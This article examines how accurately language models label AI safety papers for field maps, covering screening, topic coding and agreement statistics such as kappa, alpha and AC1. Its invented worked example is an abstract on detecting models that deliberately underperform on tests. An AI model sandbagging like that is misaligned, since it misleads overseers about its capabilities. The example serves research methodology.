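# How Reliable Are Language Models as Annotators of AI Safety Research?

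## How does a language model map a research field?

A field map is a dataset of the papers in a research field, sorted by topic, together with the counts drawn from it. People who follow AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control, use these maps to see how fast the field is growing, where its effort goes and which questions hardly anyone works on. Funders and students looking for a neglected topic can start from the counts.

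Mapping a research field starts with labelling its papers. An annotator, or coder, is a person or model that assigns labels to texts under written rules, and the codebook is the document that contains those rules. Coders used to be people, with simpler software imitating their labels when there were too many texts to label by hand. Large language models, the technology behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do most of the labelling of AI safety papers, usually from the title and abstract alone. The accuracy of the resulting counts depends on the accuracy of the labels. The few terms needed to judge the labels come partly from statistics and partly from content analysis, a method social scientists use to turn texts into data.

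### Why AI safety has no ready-made boundary

Researchers can often map an older science by counting the papers in its journals or under its heading in a repository. When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, built a public almanac of AI research, it had to write its own definition of AI safety. According to ETO's undated page *How we define AI safety tools*, the field had no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading repositories and no accepted standard for what to include.

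arXiv, the server where AI researchers post papers ahead of formal publication, divides computer science into 40 categories, none of which is named for safety or alignment. A safety paper may be listed under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computation and language, cryptography and security, or computers and society.

The earlier remark about journals needs amending, because MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October 2026 that a journal of that name was open for submissions. Its scope is too narrow to define the boundaries of the field. In a companion post with the same main title, *The Alignment Journal*, the editors ask for work on theoretical and conceptual foundations. They are currently unlikely to review papers on ethics, governance or security engineering. They reject three kinds of paper without review: benchmark papers,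 which introduce a standard test; attacks and defences that do not engage with theory; and studies of a model's internals that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. These exclusions affect a lot of safety research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a paper with Serena Oduro, mapped ten conferences and found that 54% of the safety papers there dealt with either interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

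Any map of AI safety research has to define the field, and existing maps define it differently. ETO counts any research focused on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few bad side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, and ETO asks readers to treat these figures as estimates. Silva's definition is much narrower. It centres on very capable systems and the danger that they pursue the wrong goals, serve malicious users, escape human control or cause a catastrophe. It yields 2,182 papers for 2020 to 2025. Much of the difference in counts comes from the collections, since ETO searches a vast multi-source corpus and Silva searches ten conferences, but ETO's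 staff also warn that readers with a more specific idea of safety may have a different body of research in mind.

### From a pile of papers to a count

Most mapmakers follow roughly the same steps. They collect papers, perhaps filter them by keyword, screen them, assign topics, extract other details such as the funder, and total the results.

A map of a research field depends first on which papers are collected. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post that presents the AI Safety Research Tracker, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 on. Because the Tracker includes every accepted paper, it can report the share that are about safety as well as the number. It misses workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears.

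Another way is to follow citations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers that Claude, Anthropic's model, had found. Its author then gathered the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them and had Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as safety. This reaches beyond the conferences, but the author concedes that the database leans towards its starting papers. A line of work that seldom cites those 350 has little chance of getting in, however large it is. The total number of safety papers is also unknown, so we can't calculate what share of the field the database covers.

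An optional keyword filter saves money by reducing the number of papers a language model has to read. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compiled 114 safety phrases and 102 ethics phrases from surveys of the two fields. Of 102,329 conference papers, 11,831 matched at least one phrase, so the filter removed almost nine tenths of them. A language model then screened the matching papers and kept 6,442. The filter excludes any paper without a listed phrase before a model or a person sees it, and no later step recovers it. Silva did not use keywords because the same word can belong to different subjects. "Alignment" may concern human values or the registration of two images, and "bias" may be social or statistical.

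Screening is the annotator's first pass, which decides whether a paper belongs to the field. The mapmaker sends the model a prompt built around the codebook, along with the paper's title and abstract. Roytburg and Miller asked the model for a yes or no, a category, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence reason. Silva had the model choose one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Silva told the model to keep a paper when unsure, because a second stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but could not recover one that the first stage dropped. In the second stage, Silva used a longer prompt to have the model rate the safety concern in each paper as a side note, a co-equal goal or the primary goal. Silva then removed the papers rated as side notes, which reduced the 3,172 safety candidates to the 2,182 above.

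The next step is to sort the papers by topic. The Tracker uses a fixed list of 17 topics, from interpretability to AI welfare, and Silva uses a fixed list of 19. A model can also create the categories itself. For TRecursive, a browsable map of about 3,200 AI safety papers, one model proposed categories, another sorted papers into them, and the program repeated this inside each category until it had 515 topics. Categories created this way can fit the papers closely, but a second run may produce different ones, which makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Fixed categories make that comparison easy, but a new kind of research has to go into the closest existing category.

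Abstracts seldom name funders or institutions, so identifying them requires the full text. The Tracker matched a list of safety organisations and funders against each paper's opening page and acknowledgments, and a model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention. About 600 of some 2,300 safety papers had a verified link to a listed organisation or funder. The Tracker's makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations.

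The last step is to count the safety papers and divide by the number of accepted papers. The Tracker has 9 safety papers among 2,701 accepted in 2019 (0.3%) and 999 among 11,979 in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

### One abstract on its way through

An invented paper shows where the decisions fall. Its title is "Linear Probes Reveal Deliberate Underperformance in Chat Models", and its abstract runs:

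> Language models can deliberately fail a test they are able to pass. We instruct three open-weight models to underperform on chemistry questions and train simple classifiers on their internal activations. The classifiers separate deliberate failures from honest ones with 91% accuracy. Accuracy drops to 64% on a fourth model, which we hold out of training.

A real codebook can run to several pages, though four rules are enough here. The codebook in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), written for political-science texts, has seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the data, definitions of the categories, classification rules, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step.

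1. Label a paper "safety" if its main contribution is to understand, detect or prevent harmful or unintended behaviour in highly capable AI systems.
2. Label it "other" if it improves accuracy, speed or general reliability, or if it uses AI to make something else safer.
3. When in doubt, choose "safety".
4. Give each safety paper one topic: interpretability, deception, attacks and defences, alignment training, or other. Choose by the problem that the paper addresses, whatever its method.

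Suppose a conference accepted the paper in 2026, so it is in the collection. A keyword filter might well exclude it, because its abstract contains none of the phrases that Roytburg and Miller print in their list. Those phrases include "interpretability" and "sandbagging", the field's usual word for deliberate underperformance.

Without a filter, the paper reaches the screening step, where rule 1 easily classifies it as a safety paper. Its topic is harder to assign because its method is interpretability, since the classifiers work on the model's internals, while the problem it addresses is deception. Rule 4 assigns it to deception. Without that rule's last sentence, a careful coder could defend either label. The choice would have little effect on the count for a large topic but a noticeable effect on a small one. The Tracker lists 657 interpretability papers and 34 on scheming and deception,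 so a single paper is 0.15% of the first count and about 3% of the second.

The funder's name comes from a search of the acknowledgments. The dataset gains one row (2026, safety, deception, the funder's name), and each matching total goes up by one.

### Counting errors against a reference

To find out how often a model mislabels papers, researchers have people label a sample and compare the model's labels with these human reference labels. The reference labels may themselves be wrong or open to dispute, but for now we assume they are correct. Each paper then falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

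| | Reference: safety | Reference: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: safety** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Model: not safety** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Three rates come out of it:

- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of true safety papers that the model labels as safety.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of papers outside the field that the model labels as safety.
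- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of papers labelled as safety that truly are safety papers.

The same test can be applied to any annotator, including a list of keywords. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword filter on 225 papers with known labels, split equally among safety, ethics and unrelated papers. The filter identified 68 of the 75 safety papers, a sensitivity of 90.67%. Its false positive rate was 41.3%, so they added a language model as a second filter.

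Unlike the other two rates, precision also depends on how rare safety papers are. If 50 of 1,000 papers were about safety, a filter with the two test rates would pass about 45 of them along with some 392 of the other 950, for a precision of around 10%. The false positive rate must have been far lower in the real corpus, since under 12% of all papers matched any phrase. Two thirds of the test papers came from safety and ethics surveys, which share much of their vocabulary. But even a false positive rate of 2% would let in 19 irrelevant papers alongside the 45 safety papers, for a precision of 70%.

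### Agreement between coders

The reference labels also come from coders, and two coders working independently will not agree on everything. Raw agreement is the share of texts to which both give the same label. Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 abstracts, each marks 50 as safety, and 30 of the papers they mark are the same.

| | Coder B: safety | Coder B: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: safety** | 30 | 20 |
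| **Coder A: not safety** | 20 | 930 |

The two coders agree on 30 + 930 = 960 papers, so raw agreement is 96%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the 930 papers that neither coder would consider including. Each coder rejects 20 of the other's 50 safety papers, so a map made by one coder would share only 60% of its papers with a map made by the other.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the coders did than chance. With P for raw agreement and E for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

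κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when the coders agree on everything. To get E, imagine that both coders keep their own rates of "safety" labels but scatter the labels blindly. Each uses "safety" 5% of the time, so both land on it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both land on "not safety" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The sum is E = 0.905, and

κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095 ≈ 0.58

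Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of coders. Nakamura and colleagues, who had three, define it as one minus the ratio of the disagreement observed within texts to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels.

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The coders disagreed on 40 of the 1,000 papers, so the observed disagreement is 0.04. They gave 2,000 labels in total, 100 of which were "safety". Two of these labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (100/2,000) × (1,900/1,999) ≈ 0.095. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.095, again about 0.58. Alpha and kappa are nearly equal when two coders with similar labeling habits label many texts.

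Some methodologists consider such a correction too harsh when one label dominates. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the problem in 1990: two coders may hardly ever disagree and still get a low kappa, because the formula credits so much of their agreement to chance. Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, has the same form as kappa but another estimate of chance. The idea is that coders agree by luck only on texts where they guess, and that a very lopsided set of labels is a sign of little guessing. For two labels, with q as the average share of texts that the coders mark as safety,

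AC1 = (P − E′) / (1 − E′), where E′ = 2q(1 − q)

In the example, q is 0.05 and E′ is 0.095, so AC1 = 0.865 / 0.905 ≈ 0.96. The same thousand pairs of labels therefore give 0.58 or 0.96, depending on the formula. Two more invented cases help show what each number measures.

| 1,000 abstracts | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coder marks 50, 30 shared | 96% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
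| Each coder marks 500, 480 shared | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One coder marks 50, the other none | 95% | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.95 |

When labels are evenly split, the choice of formula makes no difference. In the last row, a coder who never finds a safety paper still gets an AC1 of 0.95, though that coder is useless for mapping a rare topic. AC1 is a reasonable measure of whether two coders label the whole corpus alike. Kappa is a better measure of whether they find the same safety papers, and the plain overlap of 30 in 50 is the best. The first two rows also show that a kappa from a test set that is half safety papers does not transfer to a corpus where one paper in twenty is about safety.

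The gap appears in real maps. Silva had a second language model repeat the check of how central safety or ethics was to each candidate paper. The two models agreed on 85% of papers, with a kappa of 0.46 and an AC1 of 0.79. The common label here was "yes", since 77% of the candidates passed.

Most researchers interpret kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are called moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. These bands are a convention and don't adjust for rare labels. The kappa of the two coders in the worked example falls in the moderate band, while their AC1 would count as almost perfect if the same bands were applied to it.

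### Reliability and validity

All of these coefficients measure reliability, the degree to which different coders, or the same coder on another day, give the same labels. They do not measure validity, which is whether a label measures the concept the researcher has in mind. For example, two copies of a program that labels every abstract containing the word "alignment" as AI safety would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but both would mislabel papers on image registration that use the word.

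Nakamura and colleagues argue that a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is easy to repeat but usually strays from the concept it is meant to measure. A rule that leaves room for judgement stays closer to the concept, but careful readers then apply it differently. They conclude that any codebook worth using keeps some ambiguity, and that this ambiguity is concentrated in certain texts, while readers agree on the rest. Without the last sentence of rule 4, the invented probe paper would be one of the ambiguous texts.

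This also limits what a comparison with human labels can show. When a model and a person disagree about an abstract, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both answers. All three cases appear in the confusion matrix as model errors.

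## How closely do language models agree with human coders?

When a model and a person label a text differently and nobody can say for certain who is right, it helps to know how often two people would differ. Nakamura and colleagues compared model-human disagreement with disagreement between people on 14 tasks from published political science. Thirteen came from articles in three leading journals. They added the last, on United Nations speeches that present climate change as a security threat, as a hard case, because such a specialised concept is probably rare in the text that models learn from. Each task was a yes-or-no question about 100 randomly drawn texts. The three authors, all doctoral students with training in political science, independently labelled every text using the same codebooks they gave to 13 language models. The oldest model, Mistral 7B, dates from May 2024 and the newest,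 GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

The three people agreed well on some concepts and hardly at all on others. Their alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and 0.73 for fiscal policy, but only 0.22 for the enforcement of smoking bans and −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. Nakamura and colleagues therefore separate the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4 from the other seven.

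| | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and a person, leaving out Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' raw agreement with one person when the other two people agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models' raw agreement with one person when the other two people disagree | 66% | 65% |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people roughly as well as people agreed with each other, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same tasks. On those less reliable tasks, the models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. This can happen when a model's labels are close to the majority view, since each person also has quirks that the others don't share. Alpha was another 0.08 higher on average when the models were compared with the majority label of the three people.

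The last two rows of the table, which average over all 13 models, show that disagreement is concentrated in particular texts. With three people and two possible labels, when two people disagree, the third person's label decides the majority. On these contested texts, the models matched the majority about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. When two people agreed, the published agreement rates imply that the third person chose the same label about 92% of the time in the more reliable tasks and 81% in the less reliable ones. The models agreed with the pair at similar rates, 89% and 81%.

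The models also disagreed with each other more often on texts where the human coders disagreed. Two randomly drawn models gave different labels about 25% of the time on those texts, compared with about 8% where the coders were unanimous.

If low agreement comes from the coding rules, better rules should raise it. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of the tasks with the lowest agreement, which asks whether a passage from the records of an international crisis discusses an adversary's domestic politics. They sharpened the definitions, specified what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with those coders. Some of the human gain may come from practice, because the same people relabelled the same texts under rules they had just written.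 The models had no such practice, so their gains are better evidence that the new codebook helped. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and had them label 20 texts from each task. The crowd workers consistently agreed with the three students less than the models did. In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported, in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, that ChatGPT was better than crowd workers at labelling relevance, stance, topic and framing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. That result has little bearing on field maps today, because the model is obsolete and few mapmakers would hire crowd workers to sort machine-learning abstracts.

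### Are people and models equivalent?

Nakamura and colleagues call humans and models "observationally equivalent", meaning that a model's labels look like those of another careful person. There are three reasons to be cautious about this claim.

The models were compared with a low human standard. Content analysts usually train their coders, run a pilot and discuss difficult cases before the real work starts. The three students did none of this, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They also had five subject specialists code texts for two of the tasks. The specialists agreed with one another on 93% of the texts that were easy for the models and 60% of those on which the models disagreed, the same rates as the students. But the specialists, like the students, worked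 alone from the written codebook, so the check shows only that expertise without joint training made little difference.

Older human labels give some further support. In one task, the six original coders had an average alpha of 0.45, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 0.44 with them. In another, the four original coders had an alpha of 0.56 among themselves, and the better models reached 0.54 and 0.57.

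Agreement coefficients also don't show whether a coder marks too many papers or too few, which matters a great deal when the goal is to count them. In the earlier example, two coders each marked 50 of 1,000 abstracts as safety and disagreed on 40, for an alpha of 0.58. A model that marked all 50 of the first coder's papers and 40 others would also disagree with that coder on 40 abstracts, and its alpha would be higher, at 0.69. But it would count 90 safety papers, while each person counted 50.

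*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a review where something similar happened. A researcher screened 445 papers for studies conducted in the software industry and kept 33. Three inexpensive models together kept 43, with a kappa of 0.77, which most readers would consider good. These figures imply that the models missed about three of the researcher's papers and added about 13. One model had treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as a sign that the study took place there. If the reviewers had kept every paper that either of two models accepted, they would have had 228 papers and a kappa of 0.13. Those papers would have included nearly all of the researcher's 33 and almost 200 others. Such a generous rule can work as a first pass if a stricter one follows, as in Silva's map, but not as the basis for a count.

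The third difficulty is that annotators can agree and all be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) had experts judge labels without knowing whether they came from people or models. For some labels, people and models agreed moderately well, but the experts endorsed neither. For others, the experts judged the labels to be better than the agreement figures would have suggested. Even on the easy texts in Nakamura and colleagues' specialist check, where almost all the models gave the same label, the specialists differed from them about one time in ten. The specialists differed from each other nearly as often, so this is weak evidence of model error, but it does show that experts can disagree about texts that almost all models label the same way.

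Recent models can apply a codebook about as consistently as an educated person working alone, but a model with human-level agreement may still produce a wrong total.

### Near-perfect scores and broad averages

Some published figures are much higher. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports that the best inexpensive models agree with the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time on ContentBench, a benchmark it introduces. The models sort 1,000 invented social-media posts about academic research into praise, critique, sarcastic critique, questions and statements of procedure. Coding 50,000 such posts would cost a few dollars.

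The reference labels came from three stronger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept a post only if all three gave it the same label, and then checked the final set by hand. This filter removes posts that models disagree on, and Nakamura and colleagues found that people often disagree on those too. It removed few posts, since the three models agreed on 500 of 518 candidates for the main half of the benchmark. But two of the models had also written the posts, making each one fit a chosen category, and real abstracts aren't written that way. Haman presents the scores as agreement on clear cases, not as proof that models equal a trained team.

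ContentBench is more informative about weak models. Half of its posts are sarcastic ones that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, mislabelled. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, scored 76% on the main half and 4% on the sarcastic half. A model can therefore label some text fairly well and still fail almost completely on another kind.

In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) looked for such unevenness across a far wider range of material. Their software, GABRIEL, uses OpenAI's GPT models to answer a researcher's question about each text in a collection. They gathered some 300 human-labelled datasets from a public repository and turned them into more than 1,000 yes-or-no tasks of up to 200 texts each. The best models had a median accuracy of 85% against the human labels, and the middle half of the tasks ranged from just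 over 70% to nearly 95%.

At the tenth percentile, however, accuracy was only around 50%, no better than coin tosses. So in roughly one task in ten, the model's labels were nearly useless or worse for reproducing the human ones. The cause could be the model, the human labels or the automated set-up, in which GPT-5 identified each dataset's task and relevant columns. Mapmakers who have not tested the model on their own codebook cannot tell whether theirs is one of these low-agreement tasks.

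Asirvatham and colleagues also conclude that GPT is broadly indistinguishable from individual human raters. They base this on 23 measures that several people had rated. GPT-5 matched the human consensus better than a typical individual did on 13, worse on three and about equally well on seven. But 21 of the measures were ratings of countries' political institutions, for which the model received a country and a year and no text, so they test the model's recall of political history. On the two that required reading, GPT-5 did better than the typical person at rating politeness and worse at rating formality. OpenAI supported the research, Asirvatham works there, and Mokski did during the study. Nakamura and colleagues had no such connection and tested models from several companies, so their results are stronger evidence of whether models rate text as people do.

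### Following the codebook or the label's name

A model may agree with human coders because it already knows roughly what a word means, but it can mislabel text when the researcher defines the word differently. Halterman and Keith (2024) give the example of "protest" in *Codebook LLMs*. One dataset of political events counts rallies in support of a person as protests, and another explicitly excludes them. A model that relies on its general notion of a protest would label these rallies the same way for both datasets, and would be wrong for at least one.

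Halterman and Keith tested small models that anyone can download, using codebooks for protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The better of the two models they tested in full scored 0.65 on the protests, 0.57 on the violence and 0.21 on the manifestos, whose codebook has 142 categories.

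They then looked for the reason with three tests on the Pakistani data:

- They added a rule that a category did not apply if the text discussed an elephant, and added a remark about elephants to some of the texts. A model that follows the codebook should change its label only when both the rule and the remark are present.
- They replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", leaving the definitions in place.
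- They swapped the names around, so that "riot", for instance, might stand above the definition of something else.

The models did poorly on the elephant test, and their accuracy fell when the category names were made uninformative or misleading. In one comparison, a model did better with the names alone than with both names and definitions. Halterman and Keith read the outputs by hand and found that the model had labeled a manifesto sentence about education spending as welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category.

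These scores are out of date because they come from 2024 models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nakamura and colleagues gave the same Pakistani codebook to newer models. On a sample of 100 texts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at alphas of 0.64 and 0.67, while the study's own three coders averaged 0.46. The dataset is public, so it may have been in the newer models' training data. However, Asirvatham and colleagues found no drop in accuracy on datasets released after a model's training ended, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

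Higher agreement does not show that the newer models would pass the elephant and swapped-name tests, which Nakamura and colleagues did not report running. The closest evidence comes from Asirvatham and colleagues, who had GPT rate 3,000 invented posts for how "pro-environment" they were. Without a definition, posts about wildlife averaged 85 out of 100. When a definition limited the term to clean energy, the same posts averaged 6, while posts about clean energy stayed at 93. The model followed the definition, but this was easier than judging an abstract that mentions safety only in passing, because the posts were simple and the definition included an explicit instruction to consider nothing else.

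### Telling error from ambiguity

A mapmaker who finds that a model and a person disagree on 15% of abstracts needs to know how much of this a better model could fix. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate it. Once reference labels exist, two new people label a small sample under the same instructions as the model. Their error rate against the reference, *h*, shows how hard the task is for people. If *m* is the model's error rate, the method divides it as follows:

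task-driven error = *h* × *m* / (*h* + *m*)

model-specific error = *m* − task-driven error

If the people are wrong on 20% of texts and the model on 30%, the task accounts for 12 percentage points of the model's error rate and the model itself for 18. Xu and colleagues use ordered grades and calculate this split separately for errors of one grade and for larger errors. A one-grade error usually means that the boundary between grades is unclear, while a larger one suggests that an annotator has misunderstood the concept. Silva's rating of how central safety is to a paper is also ordered, but topics are not.

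On four tasks from education research, GPT-5 made fewer model-specific errors than GPT-3.5, while task-driven errors changed by less than one percentage point. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the method, but the formula makes such a result likely regardless of the texts. If the human error rate stays at 20% and a better model lowers the model error rate from 40% to 30%, the task-driven part falls only from 13.3 to 12 points, while the model-specific part falls from 26.7 to 18. The formula also uses only the overall error rates, so it can't be used to tell whether people and the model made errors on the same texts.

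Looking at the texts one by one is more informative. If several people independently agree on a label and the model differs, the model is more likely to be wrong. If the people also disagree, they may have made careless mistakes or interpreted the text differently, and rereading it is often enough to tell which. For *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), three researchers checked whether a model had correctly sorted abstracts into biology and not biology. Two of them labelled each of 300 abstracts without seeing the model's answer, and they differed on 12. Rereading settled 11 of these, so nearly all were careless mistakes. It would probably settle far fewer disagreements in a task like identifying emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues recommend revising the codebook until clearer rules no longer help, and reporting a range instead of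 a single figure to allow for the texts that remain ambiguous.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that neither people nor models agreed well enough on evaluative language for their labels to be reliable. Each label applied to a whole sentence, so the researchers could not tell whether an annotator had noticed an explicit judgement or an implied one. They suggest having annotators mark the words that led them to each label. A model can easily do this for an abstract, though Halterman and Keith caution that a model's explanation does not always reflect how it chose the label.

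Researchers still disagree about how much authority human labels should have. Nakamura and colleagues see little basis for preferring a careful person's label to a capable model's on quality alone. Halterman and Keith provide some support for this view. They read a sample of model outputs and judged the human reference label to be wrong in 4% to 10% of cases. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a map of software-engineering research, takes the more traditional view that a model's labels need testing against independent human judgement. In practice the two views can coexist. A person's label may be mistaken, but the people who drew up the map decide what the concept means, and agreement among models can't show that they have understood that meaning. Models also learn from much of the same text, so agreement among ten models is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent readers.

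### From political texts to research papers

Political speeches and newspaper reports differ from machine-learning abstracts, which are short, technical and written to announce a contribution. The software-engineering map is the closest parallel to sorting AI safety papers by topic. For that map, a model read each paper's title and abstract and chose among 22 research problems, and two people independently did the same.

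| 88 software-engineering papers | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Research problem (22 categories) | 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| Research posture (3 categories) | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.68 |

The two people gave the same research-problem label to 58 of the 88 papers, and the model's agreement with a person ranged from 59 to 72 papers. With a sample of 88, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, but a further comparison on 350 human-coded cases gave a kappa of 0.72. It therefore seems that the central result from political science, that a current model sorts texts about as consistently as one more person, also holds for specialist abstracts when the categories are topics. Matching the consistency of another person is a modest standard here too, since the two people disagreed about the topic of a third of the papers.

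Agreement is higher on simpler questions about abstracts. In the biology study, the model was right about 95% of the papers it accepted and 89% of those it rejected. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) used a model to find mentions of research methods in abstracts and then decide whether each method was a form of AI. On the first step, the model had a precision of 90.5% and a recall of 99.1% against the labels that human coders had agreed on. The coders agreed only 79% of the time, so this comparison probably leaves out some of the harder abstracts. Undergraduate coders were also less accurate than experienced researchers, which is a reason not to rely on the cheapest coders for reference labels in a technical field.

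Experts can disagree with each other on questions that call for judgement. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had specialists and models assess 24 papers on microbes and cancer. Agreement among the specialists on the multiple-choice questions had an alpha of 0.34. A single answer can shift alpha a good deal with so few raters, but matching experts who agree this little is weak evidence that a model is reliable. A map that records whether a paper makes real progress on safety, or how relevant it is to catastrophic risk, would face the same problem.

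Halterman and Keith's warning about names probably also applies, at least where a map's definition departs from common usage. "Safety", "alignment" and "robustness" are familiar words with several technical meanings, and a model may default to the most common one. Mapmakers can easily test for this by replacing a category's name with a neutral code and checking whether the labels change.

The percentages themselves are not a reliable guide to agreement on AI safety research, particularly in screening, where raw agreement is inflated because safety papers are rare. Four of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks show the same effect. Fewer than 14% of the labels in those tasks were positive, and people agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but their alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was below 0.45.

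## How have existing maps of AI safety research been checked?

Makers of AI safety maps have tested their labels in very different ways, and several have published no test. The tests also cover different steps of the work. For example, comparing topic labels can't reveal a safety paper that a keyword filter removed before any model read it. The step tested and the papers used therefore matter as well as the level of agreement.

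### AI or not AI

*AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024), an early study, tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could identify AI research from titles and abstracts. This is much easier than deciding whether a paper is about safety. The reference labels came from arXiv, where authors choose subject categories for their own papers and editors review the choice. A paper counted as AI if it had at least one of seven categories, including machine learning, computer vision and robotics.

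GPT-3.5 labelled 5,000 papers. GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much to run, so it labelled only 2,500. With the best of nine prompts, GPT-4 matched arXiv's labels on 94% of papers and GPT-3.5 on 92%.

These figures are less impressive because only about 16% of the papers in the arXiv collection were AI papers. If the samples had the same mix, a program that always answered "not AI" would have scored 84%. GPT-3.5 scored lower than that, 76% to 79%, with the three plainest prompts. It caught up once Toney-Wails and colleagues told it to answer "AI" only when confident.

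A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how the errors would affect a count. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer for 6% of the papers that had no AI category. In a collection where 84% of papers are not AI, it would wrongly include about 5 of every 100 papers and correctly include about 15. By arXiv's labels, a quarter of the resulting map would not be AI research. AI safety makes up roughly 5% of the papers at the big conferences. At that share, the same error rates would produce more wrong inclusions than correct ones.

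Some of the disagreements probably come from the labelling scheme rather than from errors by GPT-4. GPT-4 did worst on robotics, at 84%. The scheme counts a study of a robot arm's mechanics as AI if its authors filed it under robotics, although many readers wouldn't call it AI. GPT-4 did best on papers filed under machine learning (99%) and artificial intelligence (98%), and Toney-Wails and colleagues raise the possibility that it had memorised some of them during training.

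They also asked both models for the probability that each paper was relevant to AI. GPT-4's median answer was 0.95 both for papers it correctly accepted and for papers it correctly rejected, so its answers seem to reflect confidence in the label rather than the probability of relevance. For AI papers it wrongly rejected, the median was 0.2. If that pattern held for newer models, a mapmaker could look for missing papers among the low-confidence rejections. Roytburg and Miller, and separately Silva, asked their models for a confidence rating, but neither study reports using it to choose papers for a human to check.

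In a second experiment, Toney-Wails and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on GPT's labels for about 76,000 papers from across the sciences and tested it on papers from 13 leading AI conferences. It labelled 82% of them as AI, compared with 73% for a classifier trained on arXiv's labels. Every paper in this test counted as AI, so the figures measure only sensitivity, and a classifier that labelled everything "AI" would have scored 100%. The classifier trained on GPT's labels still missed 16% of the papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

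AI safety papers are harder to distinguish from other machine-learning papers, which use the same vocabulary and methods, than from most other arXiv papers, which are about subjects such as physics and mathematics. arXiv also has no safety category, so people mapping the field have to produce the reference labels themselves.

### Two filters, tested separately

Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword filter and their language model on different sets of papers. The filter's safety phrases found about 91% of the safety papers in its test set. Its ethics phrases did less well, finding 80% of the ethics papers with a false positive rate of 56%.

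Even the safety result is probably too favourable. Roytburg and Miller drew the safety and ethics papers at random from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. Papers cited in a survey are likely to share its vocabulary, so the keywords would probably find a smaller share of safety papers in general. Two graduate researchers, one from each field, also reviewed the keyword lists, which guards against odd choices but doesn't show how many papers the keywords miss.

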